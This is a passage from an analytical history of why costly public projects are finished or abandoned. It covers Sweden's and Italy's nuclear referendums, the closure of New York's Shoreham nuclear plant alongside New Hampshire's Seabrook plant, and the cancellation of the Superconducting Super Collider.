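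Within weeks of the vote, Fälldin's new government allowed the owners to load fuel into four finished reactors. The state later paid the owners about 4 billion crowns for the delay the referendum had caused. By 1985 all twelve reactors were running and nuclear output had tripled. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than forecast, so the state-owned utility Vattenfall cut its prices in 1983 to find buyers, and other producers did the same. About half the additional electricity went into heating houses, even though Line 2 had included a ban on electric heating. This is the kind of policy feedback that protects a program, because each electrically heated house gave another family an interest in cheap nuclear power.

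The anti-nuclear movement had no plan for a defeat in the referendum, and it could hardly dispute an expansion that voters had just approved. Most of its activists left, which removed most of the organized opposition for years. The vote also gave the three parties that supported nuclear power a democratic argument for finishing the reactors. Kaijser titled his chapter "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power", which may overstate the referendum's effect, since those parties already had an overwhelming majority in parliament and might have finished the reactors anyway.

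The Chernobyl accident, which spread radioactive fallout over northern and eastern Sweden, tested this settlement. Birgitta Dahl, the energy minister, who had campaigned for Line 2, proposed that one reactor close in 1994 and another in 1996. Parliament agreed, and Dahl called the decision "irreversible". Industry and the trade unions objected that the closures would eliminate jobs. In 1990 Rune Molin, a union leader who had been the main spokesman for Line 2, took over the energy portfolio. The next year his party and two others agreed to postpone the closures indefinitely.

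Sweden did close two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005, because they stood only 20 kilometers from Copenhagen and had long troubled relations with Denmark. The other ten were still operating in 2010 and, after upgrades, could generate more electricity than all twelve had in 1985. *Closure of Nuclear Power Plants in Germany, Sweden and France* (2020) attributes the missed deadline to political inaction, since the legal tools were available. Parliament had set a final date without a schedule for individual reactors, so each closure needed a new decision, which industry and the unions could fight. By 2009 the government had abandoned the phase-out policy, as Bergenäs reported in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out*.

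### Italy's vote and the closures that followed

In Italy a referendum can repeal a law but cannot introduce one, so opponents of nuclear power could not propose a ban. After Chernobyl, they gathered more than a million signatures for each of three narrower proposals. In November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal:

- the power of CIPE, a committee of economic ministers, to choose a site for a plant when local authorities had failed to decide in time;
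- payments to municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants;
- permission for Enel, the state electricity company, to take part in nuclear projects abroad.

The shares in favor of repeal were 80.6, 79.7 and 71.8 percent, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear organization. About 65 percent of the electorate voted.

None of this affected plants that were already running or approved. The largest of these was at Montalto di Castro, on the coast northwest of Rome, where Enel was building two 982-megawatt reactors. In a bill to suspend all nuclear work, *Norme per la sospensione della localizzazione, della costruzione e dell'esercizio di impianti*, the senators Boato and Sirtori (1987) accused the energy agencies of hurrying construction to create a fait accompli before the vote. They predicted that supporters would then argue against "wasting" the work done at Montalto. An American nuclear executive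 had recommended the same strategy to the industry. By December 1987 the plant was more than 70 percent complete, but the strategy failed because the major parties had changed sides.

The Socialists, part of the governing coalition, and the Communists, who led the opposition, had traditionally supported nuclear power, but both backed repeal after Chernobyl. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in government, feared losing votes and left the matter to their supporters' consciences, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks*. The Catalan magazine *El Temps* reported in 1987 that the Communists and Christian Democrats had eventually joined the winning side more to avoid a defeat than from conviction. The Socialists had been the firmest supporters of repeal, and now demanded a new energy policy as a condition of staying in the coalition.

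CIPE suspended work on the nuclear part of Montalto within weeks of the vote. In late December it closed the old plant at Latina, which had already stopped running, and suspended work on a second plant at Trino. In March 1988 Prime Minister Giovanni Goria, a Christian Democrat, decided to resume construction at Montalto, as he was legally free to do. The Socialist leadership rejected the decision, and Goria resigned the same day, as Criscuoli (1988) reported in the Communist newspaper *L'Unità*. The next government suspended the work again in April and ended it for good by decree in August. On July 26, 1990, CIPE also closed Italy's last two nuclear plants, Caorso and the original plant at Trino, which had not run since 1987.

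Gerlini, the historian of the Italian program in Kirchhof, argues that the law required none of these closures and that only the parties' change of position explains them. The same change made a small prototype reactor at Latina useless. In 1982 a government commission had doubted the reactor's commercial value but concluded that it was too far advanced to stop. Enel's contractors finished it, but nobody ever loaded it with fuel. The commission had considered how little it would cost to finish the reactor, but the expected benefit was by then even smaller.

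### How Italy paid for Montalto

The government announced that Enel would convert Montalto to fossil fuels. A technical commission compared six options and preferred two that involved building an entirely new power station, because it considered reusing the nuclear plant's turbines complicated and less reliable. Enel set aside 2,200 billion lire for the new station, according to L'Unità (1989). The station stands beside the old one and has been fully available only since August 1999, according to *Relazione sui vincoli territoriali, urbanistici ed ambientali*, a report on the site. Enel had expected the two nuclear units to be ready in 1991 and 1992. It emptied the nuclear buildings and fenced them off. The municipality ordered Enel to demolish them at its own expense, and a regional court later rejected Enel's appeal, according to 9colonne's *Former Montalto di Castro nuclear power plant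 must be destroyed*.

The government compensated the people with the most to lose. In March 1988 it promised the suspended construction workers full wages (Polacchi, 1988, *Sul salario vincono gli operai*). Enel and its contractors received much more. Italy's energy regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, reviewed these payments in *Verifica di congruità dei criteri adottati per determinare i rimborsi degli oneri* (1998). Between 1990 and 1994 the authorities recognized costs of 10,738 billion lire for all the halted and closed plants, or about €5.5 billion at Italy's euro conversion rate. Enel's share was 8,881 billion and the contractors' 1,857 billion. Interest on late payments added more than 4,500 billion by the end of 1997.

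Electricity customers paid, but they may hardly have noticed. Their bills already included a temporary surcharge for earlier fuel costs. It was due to end in December 1988, but the government kept it and used the revenue to repay Enel. CIPE noted that international energy prices were low enough to cover the cost this way without burdening the state budget or substantially changing the price of electricity. The termination cost was probably easier for customers to accept as a missed price cut than as a new tax.

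It also made the payments easier to inflate. From 1990 the government used part of the surcharge to fill an unrelated gap in its revenue. In 1998 the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas found that Enel had received too much for its stocks of nuclear fuel, which included enrichment services for reactors that would not have started before 1991 or 1994. The regulator also found that the fund making the payments had miscalculated interest in the companies' favor.

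### Dependence, ownership and the form of the decision

| | Austria, 1978 | Sweden, 1980 | Italy, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors in service at the vote | 0 | 6 | 3 not yet retired, some already idle |
| Finished or under construction | 1 | 6 | 2 at Montalto, early work at Trino |
| Owners | Federal and state electricity companies | Vattenfall, private and municipal companies | Enel |
| Who bore the cost | Taxpayers | The state, for the delay | Electricity customers |
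| Reactors in service ten years later | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The clearest difference is how much each country relied on nuclear electricity. Zwentendorf was expensive, but nobody yet depended on it, so Austria could reject it without losing any existing electricity supply. In Italy, Caorso and Trino had a combined capacity of about 1,120 megawatts, according to Altronovecento's *Bisogno di storia* (2011), roughly a third of the capacity of the fossil-fuel station that replaced Montalto. Sweden would have had to replace six working reactors in ten years, or twelve after 1985. Supporters of Lines 1 and 2 argued that it would be an enormous loss not to use existing reactors, but they could also warn credibly about jobs and electricity supply, which was harder for Zwentendorf's supporters to do.

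Whether a country had its own reactor industry explains the difference less well. Sweden had one, but so did Italy, and according to Gerlini, Italian firms had been internationally competitive since 1975. They still lost their home market and accepted compensation.

Accidents alone do not explain the pattern either. Austria voted no before Three Mile Island. Sweden kept expanding nuclear power after it, and Chernobyl did not delay the Swedish program even though it contaminated parts of the country. Chernobyl did set off Italy's reversal, but through competition between parties. The Socialists could gain votes by abandoning nuclear power, and their partners could not govern without them. The Austrian People's Party had a similar incentive to reject Zwentendorf while supporting nuclear power. In Sweden, the three parties in favor of nuclear power kept the referendum from becoming a contest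 between government and opposition, and together they won it.

The form of the decision affected how long it lasted. Austria's ban took effect at once and was hard to repeal. Sweden promised to phase out nuclear power within thirty years, which left future governments to carry out the promise against organized resistance. A cancellation can therefore become entrenched, just as a program can, provided it takes effect before the program's beneficiaries have recovered.

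These three cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition mattered. Sweden had the most reactors, the most dependence on them and the most private owners, and any of these might have protected its program. Public ownership made cancellation easier to finance, because Austria and Italy could spread the loss over millions of taxpayers or customers. But it did not make cancellation likely, since Sweden's Vattenfall was state-owned too. No private utility in the three countries had to absorb the loss of a finished plant.

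## The Shoreham nuclear plant, 1966–1994

The Shoreham nuclear plant stood on the north shore of Long Island, about 55 miles from New York City. Unlike the Austrian and Italian plants, it belonged to a private utility, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), whose shareholders stood to lose their investment if it never ran. LILCO spent $5.6 billion on the plant and tested the reactor at low power. In February 1989 it agreed to hand the plant over to New York State for $1, and seven weeks later the federal government licensed the plant to run at full power. The Los Angeles Times article *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* reports that American utilities had cancelled more than 100 other nuclear plants since construction at Shoreham began, but none of those had reached the testing stage.

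### How the cost rose

| Date | Planned capacity | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about 500 MW | $65–75 million | – |
| 1967 | 540 MW | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 MW | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 MW | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1979 | 820 MW | over $2 billion | early 1980s |
| Final | 809 MW | $5.6 billion | largely complete in 1984 |

Most of these figures come from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), and the 1979 figures come from the New York Supreme Court Appellate Division's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1990). The larger reactor explains little of the increase, because the cost per kilowatt of capacity also rose, from about $230 in the 1967 estimate to about $6,900 in the final accounting.

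LILCO mainly blamed Shoreham's high cost on changing federal safety requirements, which made its builders tear out equipment already installed. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) summarizes a 1982 brochure in which the company also cited late deliveries, inflation of more than 10 percent a year, and contracts that reimbursed builders for whatever the work cost. Interest and other carrying costs came to $2 billion, more than a third of the total. In December 1985 the state's Public Service Commission (PSC), which set LILCO's rates, attributed $1.4 billion of the cost to management's errors and barred the company from charging customers for that part.

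LILCO spent $5.6 billion on Shoreham through a series of decisions to continue. In 1973 it expected to finish the plant for about a tenth of that, and more than half of the final cost came after 1979. Because the estimates of the remaining cost were much too low, an owner who believed them and ignored the money already spent might have continued each time.

In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) used the Shoreham project, which they date from 1966, to extend research on escalation of commitment from individuals to whole organizations. They found that the case supported a temporal model, in which the forces that keep a project going change as it proceeds. *The psychology of project termination* sorts such forces into project, psychological, social, organizational and contextual ones.

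Shoreham's history fits a sequence of this kind. In the 1960s the project's prospects were reason enough to build it, because demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10 percent a year and the federal Atomic Energy Commission was urging utilities to build nuclear plants. LILCO then defended Shoreham through years of hostile public hearings, which gave its managers a reputation to protect. By the early 1980s LILCO had put so much money into the plant that abandoning it could bankrupt the company. It could not charge customers for the interest on its construction loans while it was still building, and the plant might never bring in any revenue unless it ran.

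The psychological forces are hard to confirm because even managers with no attachment to the plant would have needed the revenue and wanted to finish it.

### A veto that nobody had planned

Before 1979, state and local governments prepared for nuclear accidents voluntarily, if at all. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that "almost total confusion" had dominated the emergency response outside the plant. It recommended that state authorities draw up emergency plans before a utility received an operating license, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency.

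A 1980 law let the NRC license a nuclear plant without local consent. The NRC could rely on a state or local emergency plan that met its guidelines or, if no such plan existed, on one from the utility that gave "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe. But the detailed standards that the NRC issued that August assumed close cooperation between utilities and governments. They did not address what would happen if a government refused, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). This gave local governments an informal veto. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, had no formal power over a nuclear license, whereas a council that refuses a data center today normally uses its own power over land.

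The county could use this veto alone because the NRC required a plan for the area within 10 miles of the plant, all of which lay in Suffolk County or on the waters of Long Island Sound. On February 17, 1983, the county legislature resolved by 15 votes to 1 that the county could not evacuate its residents safely. Governor Mario Cuomo then ordered state officials not to approve any plan sponsored by LILCO. Officials argued that Long Island had water on three sides and heavy traffic even on ordinary days.

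Supporters of the plant thought the danger was exaggerated. Stephen Musolino, a health physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory who lived near Shoreham, told Bolger and Twarowski (*Nuclear Waste*, 2009) that an accident might take days to release any radiation, which would leave people time to walk away.

LILCO wrote its own emergency plan. In 1985 an NRC licensing board found it inadequate, because nothing suggested that the state or county would take part and the board would not guess what they might do in a real accident. Federal officials tested the plan without local participation in 1986 and eventually approved it.

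In August 1985, with the dispute unresolved, LILCO began running the reactor at up to 5 percent of its capacity. Even at that level, it contaminated the fuel and parts of the plant, which raised the cost of abandoning the plant. LILCO's managers told the New York State Comptroller that they had thought a full license was likely and that further delay would only add to the cost. Running the reactor went further than the nuclear executive's advice to pour concrete early, but it did not end the opposition.

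Delay also helped the opponents. By 1986 carrying costs on the idle plant were about $30 million a month, so a year's delay cost about $360 million, nearly three times the entire 1967 estimate. Refusing to plan cost the county little. Peter Maniscalco, who camped in a car near the plant for 55 days in 1989, told Bolger and Twarowski that the protesters only had to keep the dispute going until LILCO defeated itself.

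The NRC gradually removed the veto. In a 1986 ruling on Shoreham, it reasoned that state and county officials would have to help in a serious accident, and would then use LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". In October 1987 the agency made this "realism doctrine" a general rule. When judging a utility's plan, it could now presume that officials would generally follow the plan in an emergency, unless there was evidence that they would not. New York, Suffolk County and Massachusetts challenged the rule, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld it in September 1988, finding the NRC's prediction consistent with common sense.

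The NRC granted Shoreham's full license on April 20, 1989. The county's refusal had delayed the license by years but not prevented it. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who opposed Shoreham and later ran the state authority that took it over, said the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made a deal to close it.

### The state buys the plant

New York could not refuse Shoreham a license, but it controlled LILCO's rates and could try to buy the company. LILCO was by then very unpopular. In *Newsday*'s polls, opposition to the plant rose from 43 percent of Long Islanders in 1981 to 74 percent in 1986. Chernobyl and Hurricane Gloria probably both contributed. After the hurricane struck in September 1985, parts of eastern Long Island had no power for up to two weeks, and LILCO's chairman, William Catacosinos, stayed on vacation in Italy.

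In July 1986 the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), with the power to buy LILCO's shares or assets or take them by eminent domain. In the law, the legislature called the company's decisions to build Shoreham "imprudent". LIPA could buy the shares or assets only if it expected electricity rates to be no higher as a result, and it had to close Shoreham once it owned the plant. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991), the law also barred LIPA from operating a nuclear plant. The state could therefore close Shoreham by acquiring it, whatever the NRC decided about its safety.

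After the NRC's new rule stopped requiring local participation, Cuomo redoubled his efforts to close the plant. LIPA offered LILCO's shareholders $8.75 a share in March 1988, $10 in April and $12 in May, and the company's board rejected all three offers. The state then prepared a $7.8 billion takeover bid and gave LILCO until midnight on May 25 to sell the plant instead, according to Time. The two sides announced an agreement about an hour and a half after the deadline.

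The threat of a takeover may have been weaker than it looked. That July, the PSC's analysts testified that a settlement would bring greater benefits than a takeover, whose risks would probably offset any savings. LILCO's finances were the stronger reason to settle, because it faced bankruptcy without a large rate increase. At the end of 1988 its operations brought in $235 million in cash, but it needed $575 million in 1989 for maturing debts and new investment, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO*.

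The PSC had refused LILCO a rate increase in September 1987. The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry lobby, interpreted the refusal as a warning that LILCO would get no increase if Shoreham received its license. If so, opening the plant would not have rescued the company. For LILCO, the benefit B in the continuation rule depended more on what the PSC would let it charge for the plant's electricity than on how much the plant could generate.

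Under the 1988 agreement, the state would pay $1 for the plant and allow rate increases of 5 percent a year for at least three years and possibly ten. LILCO would pay for decommissioning, which was expected to cost more than $400 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Cuomo's press secretary expected closure to bring the company a large tax write-off. The write-off and the rate increases were supposed to restore LILCO's credit rating and let it refinance $2 billion of debt more cheaply. LILCO could keep applying for its federal license, but a standstill clause barred it from running the plant above the test level even if it got the license.

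The agreement needed the legislature's approval and lapsed when the legislature did not act. Cuomo and Catacosinos signed a second one on February 28, 1989. Two weeks earlier, LILCO had settled a racketeering suit that had also threatened to bankrupt it. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989) reported that Suffolk County had accused the company of lying to the PSC to obtain rate increases. In the settlement, LILCO agreed to $400 million in rate reductions and refunds.

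The second agreement kept the $1 price and again barred LILCO from operating the plant. It relied on powers the legislature had given LIPA in 1986, so the legislature, which had defeated the first agreement, did not have to vote again. The PSC, LIPA, the New York Power Authority and LILCO's shareholders still had to approve it.

### Objections from Washington and from the school district

When the NRC issued the full license that April, the New York *Daily News* compared the event to a bon voyage party for a *Titanic* that had already hit the iceberg (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). The license allowed LILCO to run the plant but did not require it to.

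The federal government then joined business groups and others in suing to overturn the agreement, arguing that the governor and the state authorities had exceeded their powers. In October 1991 the New York Court of Appeals ruled against them. It agreed with a lower court that the 1986 law gave LIPA discretion broad enough to acquire Shoreham alone and leave the rest of LILCO in private hands.

The plant also had defenders nearby. A teacher in the Shoreham-Wading River school district told Bolger and Twarowski that the plant had supplied roughly $32 million of the district's budget of about $40 million. From July 1989 the district and a group of scientists and engineers asked the NRC to act against LILCO. In their *Fifth Supplement to the Section 2.206 Request*, they argued that the company had committed itself to certain staffing levels when it accepted the license. Policy feedback had created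 a constituency with a strong interest in the plant, but the taxes benefited a small district, while LILCO's more than one million customers bore the plant's cost.

The NRC approved the transfer to LIPA in February 1992. LIPA's contractors finished decommissioning the plant in late 1994, for $181.5 million.

### How the loss moved to customers

| Who bore it | What they bore |
|---|---|
| LILCO's shareholders | $1.4 billion in disallowed costs; five years without dividends, worth about $1 billion by LILCO's estimate |
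| Electricity customers | $4.2 billion of construction cost, plus a return on it; about $965 million for closure and property costs |
| Federal taxpayers | Revenue lost through LILCO's tax deductions and, after 1998, through tax-exempt public debt |

LILCO could recover money from a plant it would never run because the settlement created a new asset on the company's books. The main part of this asset equaled the present value of the future income the settlement promised, according to the Long Island Lighting Company's *Form 10-K* for 1994. The PSC treated it like an investment in a working plant. LILCO charged customers a fortieth of the original amount each year, plus a return on what remained. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* calculated that LILCO would collect $14 billion over 40 years for an investment of $4 billion.

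Six rate increases between February 1989 and December 1993 raised LILCO's rates by about 31 percent in total. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, or 32 percent of its bill, and the average business paid $3,735. Shareholders had also lost a lot, but the company could deduct more than $780 million of the disallowed cost from its taxable income. LILCO officials said depreciation would have brought a similar benefit if the plant had run.

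In May 1998 LIPA bought LILCO after all, with an initial debt of $8.07 billion. Rates fell by 20 percent, because the authority did not pay the same taxes as LILCO and could borrow more cheaply. According to the Long Island Press (2011), the takeover also left customers with Shoreham's debts and released shareholders and bondholders from them. In 2009 LIPA still owed about $7 billion, half of it for Shoreham.

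Customers would have had to pay for the plant even if it had opened. LIPA commissioned a study that found LILCO's rates would be lower without Shoreham, so the state could present closure as the cheaper choice. That comparison depended on how regulators would divide the costs between the company and its customers, and it did not show that the plant was worthless to the public.

The public case for closing Shoreham was weaker under the continuation rule because the plant, like Zwentendorf, was already finished. By the end of 1994, LILCO had reported about $494 million in closure costs, excluding local taxes and after subtracting salvage proceeds. Some of this spending would have been necessary anyway when the plant reached the end of its life.

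The value of the electricity lost by closing the plant was harder to judge. According to the New York State Comptroller, LILCO forecast in the 1990s that Long Island would need no additional generating capacity until at least 2005, and the State Energy Office agreed. But in 2002 a gas-fired plant opened at Shoreham as part of a plan to avoid blackouts on the island. LILCO also generated 37 percent of its electricity from oil in 1992, and the nuclear plant could have replaced some of that. The American Nuclear Energy Council had accused Cuomo of betting that oil would stay cheap for 15 years.

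Ross and Staw also used Shoreham to develop a theory of how escalation ends, and they point to the negotiated agreement as the way LILCO got out. The settlement changed the company's incentives because LILCO no longer had to run the plant to recover most of its cost. A change of leadership alone does not explain the exit, although people who inherit a project usually commit less to it and LILCO's officials reported a major management shake-up because of Shoreham. Catacosinos was already in charge when the hurricane struck in 1985, and the company kept pursuing a license for more than three years after that.

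### Seabrook, the plant that opened

The Seabrook plant, on the coast of New Hampshire, had many of the same troubles as Shoreham but still opened in 1990. Irvin Bupp, who reviewed the project during construction, called it "an unqualified financial disaster" and blamed both regulators and its main owner, the Public Service Company of New Hampshire. A dispute over the cooling system's environmental effects lasted three years in the mid-1970s. The company went bankrupt in January 1988.

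Part of Massachusetts lies within 10 miles of the Seabrook plant, and the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, also refused to help plan for an evacuation. Massachusetts was one of the governments that lost the 1988 case over the NRC's rule, and the ruling went to the board reviewing Seabrook's emergency plans. The rule helped both Shoreham and Seabrook get a license.

The state governments opposing the two plants had different powers. New York regulated LILCO's rates, had an authority that could buy the company, and could offer it customers' money in return for closing Shoreham. Massachusetts had none of these powers over a New Hampshire utility, and New Hampshire's own government supported the plant. Massachusetts could obstruct the plant only by refusing to cooperate in evacuation planning, and it lost that power when the NRC stopped requiring its cooperation.

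Seabrook also shows why a bankruptcy at LILCO might not have closed Shoreham. Creditors who take over a finished plant can ignore what it cost to build, and will want to run it if the electricity is worth more than the cost of fuel and staff. Cuomo insisted on destroying Shoreham so that nobody could revive it. Public Service Company of New Hampshire's customers had a working plant, though their electricity was expensive too. In the summer of 1994 they paid 14.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 18 cents on Long Island and a national average of 9.3.

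## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1983–1993

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a particle accelerator that the Department of Energy (DOE) was building about 30 miles south of Dallas, Texas. American physicists had recommended such a machine in 1983. Two beams of protons would travel in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring and collide with more than 20 times the energy of any existing American accelerator. Physicists hoped the collisions would produce the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had found. They expected no practical use for the results in the near term. Congress stopped the project in October 1993. The DOE's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* puts it at about 20 percent complete that July, so most of the money had not yet been spent, unlike at Shoreham.

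The federal government had spent about $1.6 billion, and Texas had contributed $279 million plus land and services, according to *Federal Research* (1994), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. A physics panel's chronology on RootsWeb's *Super Collider* reports that contractors had dug 17 shafts and about 23 kilometers of tunnel, more than a quarter of the main ring. A string of magnets had passed its first major test in August 1992, and the panel knew of no technical problem that would have prevented completion.

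In April 1992, GAO's *Federal Research* told Congress that continued funding for the collider would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help pay. Costs did rise and other countries did not help, but Congress cancelled the collider 18 months after the report.

### From $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion

| Date | Estimated total cost | Main reason for the change |
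|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion in 1988 prices, or $5.3 billion with future inflation | First estimate given to Congress |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Congress had funded less construction than planned |
| 1990 | $8.4–11.8 billion | Three reviews of a new design |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | DOE's official figure for the new design |
| Mid-1993 | over $11 billion | Omitted costs and a slower schedule |
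| October 1993 | $11–13 billion | Unofficial estimates |

The two figures for 1987 are the same estimate in different prices. *October 1993*, published by the American Physical Society, attributes the difference to the detectors that would record the collisions. But Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, shows that the lower figure already included $719 million for detectors. Webre also warned that the four accelerators the Department of Energy had built in the 1980s had cost an average of 46 percent more than planned, though two had stayed on budget and the other two had overrun badly. An overrun of that average size would have raised the collider's cost to $6.4 billion in 1988 prices.

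Design changes account for most of the next cost increase. Experience with a German accelerator, and simulations of protons making ten million turns of the ring, convinced the designers that the beam needed more room. They widened the opening in the main magnets from 40 to 50 millimeters and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the ring. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) puts the cost of reducing the design's risks at roughly $2 billion. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky proposed saving hundreds of millions of dollars by lowering the collision energy from 40 to 35 trillion electron volts. Nearly everyone else wanted the full energy, to be sure of finding the Higgs boson or whatever took its place.

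There was also a political reason to refuse a smaller machine. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning its own collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a tunnel it was already building. A less powerful American collider would have added less to what the LHC could do, so Congress would have had more reason to ask why the United States did not simply join the European project.

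According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1993), the official estimate of $8.25 billion included $1.28 billion for inflation and $843 million for contingencies, neither of which was an overrun. Without the contingency reserve, DOE expected the machine to cost about $6.1 billion in 1990 prices.

Rezendes (1993), in *Federal Research*, told a House subcommittee that the jump to $11 billion had two causes. DOE had left out $1.2 billion, mainly for detectors and for operating parts of the laboratory before the collider was ready. President Clinton's first budget then extended the schedule by three years, which added $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. Together with the official estimate, these items come to just over $11 billion, so the figure included nothing for management failures beyond what the contingency reserve could cover.

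Those failures could raise the cost further. Universities Research Association, the university consortium that ran the project, had identified $2 billion in possible increases. Officials thought $600 million of this was likely, enough to use up most of the reserve with more than 80 percent of the work still to do. GAO reported that the main construction contract was 51 percent over budget and heading for a $630 million overrun. DOE replied that trends so early in a project were unreliable. In the summer of 1993, DOE's own 75-member review committee found progress satisfactory but warned that the cost could reach $9.95 billion even without Clinton's slower schedule, according to the American Institute of Physics's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993).

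Congress's lack of reliable figures was a more serious problem. The consortium did not produce a monthly cost report from its required control system until December 1992, and the reports were still inaccurate the following June. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996) found that a subcontractor had retroactively altered its reports, which removed a recorded overrun of $47.6 million. It also found that DOE's independent estimators had estimated the cost at $11.8 billion in 1990, before the department gave Congress a figure of $8.2 billion.

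Attempts to save money made the collider more expensive. The laboratory calculated that limiting federal funding to $650 million a year would delay completion by 18 months and add $570 million to the cost. At $550 million a year, the collider could never be finished, because overhead and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. A DOE official thought managers could avoid some of this by rearranging the work. Clinton's budget projected $551 million for 1995, with larger sums only later in the decade. Each cut raised the cost to complete, which gave opponents another reason to cut. This resembles self-undermining feedback, although opponents caused part of the increase by winning earlier cuts.

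By the autumn of 1993, finishing the collider would have cost about $9 billion more, while officials guessed that stopping might cost $1.1 billion. If nothing could be salvaged, the continuation rule favored finishing only if the machine was worth at least $8 billion, even before counting its running costs, which DOE had put at $270 million a year. Members of Congress could reasonably disagree about whether the discoveries were worth that much. After spending more than $1.5 billion, the government had a larger bill ahead of it than the $5.9 billion the whole project had been expected to cost in 1989.

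### How the coalition shrank

While DOE was choosing a site, 25 states competed for the collider and politicians across the country called it vital. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Representative George Brown wrote in an essay reproduced by RootsWeb that this interest "vanished in a flash" once Texas won in November 1988. The House record suggests a slower change, since in June 1989, seven months after the decision, members voted 330 to 93 against reducing the collider's funds, according to Voteview. The losing states did not immediately turn against the project, but they had much less reason to defend it when the price went up.

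Supporters tried to make up for the lost interest with contracts, as the supersonic transport's supporters had done. By July 1993 they counted more than 45,000 contracts in 48 states. But they credited the collider with only about 7,000 jobs, fewer than 150 per state if spread evenly, and Texas had more than an even share. Texans' enthusiasm for those jobs made it easier for opponents to present the project as a favor to one state.

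The plan also relied on $1.7 billion from other countries. By the end of September 1992, DOE had about $15 million in pledges, labor and materials from India, Russia and China, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). The Reagan administration had launched the collider to restore American leadership in physics, and the government settled the design and site before it seriously sought partners. It then asked them for unrealistic amounts. The $25 million it expected from Canada was more than Canada's annual budget for high-energy physics. European countries also had their own collider to pay for.

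That left Japan, which wanted assurance that Congress would keep funding the project, while Congress wanted to see foreign money first. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013), the Japanese expected President George H. W. Bush to ask for a contribution when he visited in early 1992, but the talks produced no contribution. In early 1993 O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan for a billion dollars. The National Security Council objected that the request might seem to put the collider ahead of Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it. Riordan, who found the memos about the letter in Clinton's presidential library, thinks a contribution of that size might have saved the project.

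Physicists disagreed about the collider too. Webre had estimated that building it would take 7 percent of federal spending on basic research for five years if the total did not grow, while high-energy physicists made up about 3 percent of the country's basic researchers. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, was among the scientists who opposed the project in editorials and congressional hearings. As with mass transit and the supersonic airliner, people opposed the program because they feared for their own funding. Its cancellation brought other branches of physics no additional money.

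The end of the Cold War removed another argument for the collider, because Congress no longer funded basic research to compete with the Soviet Union. Raddick noted this in an account of a later panel discussion about the project's failure. The United States was also in a recession and had not received the large savings it expected from lower defense spending.

The project then lost its most powerful Texan supporter when Clinton defeated Bush in November 1992. Clinton also supported the collider, but put less effort into it. Kay Bailey Hutchison's election in 1993 gave Texas two Republican senators, both vocal critics of Clinton's economic program. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) observed that nobody regarded the cancellation as a defeat for the new administration. Clinton had inherited the project, so he had little personal reason to insist on it.

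### The House votes and the Senate's rescue

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Share in favor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | 78% | Voteview |
| 1991 | House | 251 | 165 | 60% | APS |
| July 10, 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | 63% | Voteview |
| June 17, 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | 44% | Los Angeles Times |
| Aug. 3, 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | 66% | Voteview |
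| June 24, 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | 35% | AIP |
| Sept. 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | 58% | AIP |
| Oct. 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | 34% | AIP |

The House first voted to stop the collider in June 1992, shortly after narrowly rejecting a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget. Representative Dennis Eckart of Ohio told the amendment's supporters that the collider vote was "an opportunity to put our votes where our voices were", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992).

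The Senate rescued the project that August. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled its funding, was one of the best vote counters in Congress. The Senate's position prevailed in negotiations with the House, which angered the collider's opponents there. Even so, Congress provided only about $515 million of the $650 million Bush requested for 1993.

Supporters tried the same method the next year. The House voted in June to end the project, but the Senate voted in September to provide the full $640 million Clinton had requested. Supporters then kept opponents out of the negotiations and wrote the full amount into the final bill. This let Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York ask colleagues whether they would let themselves "be sabotaged by a small group of appropriations conferees". AIP suggested that by seeking full funding, supporters may have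 lost the chance to save part of the project.

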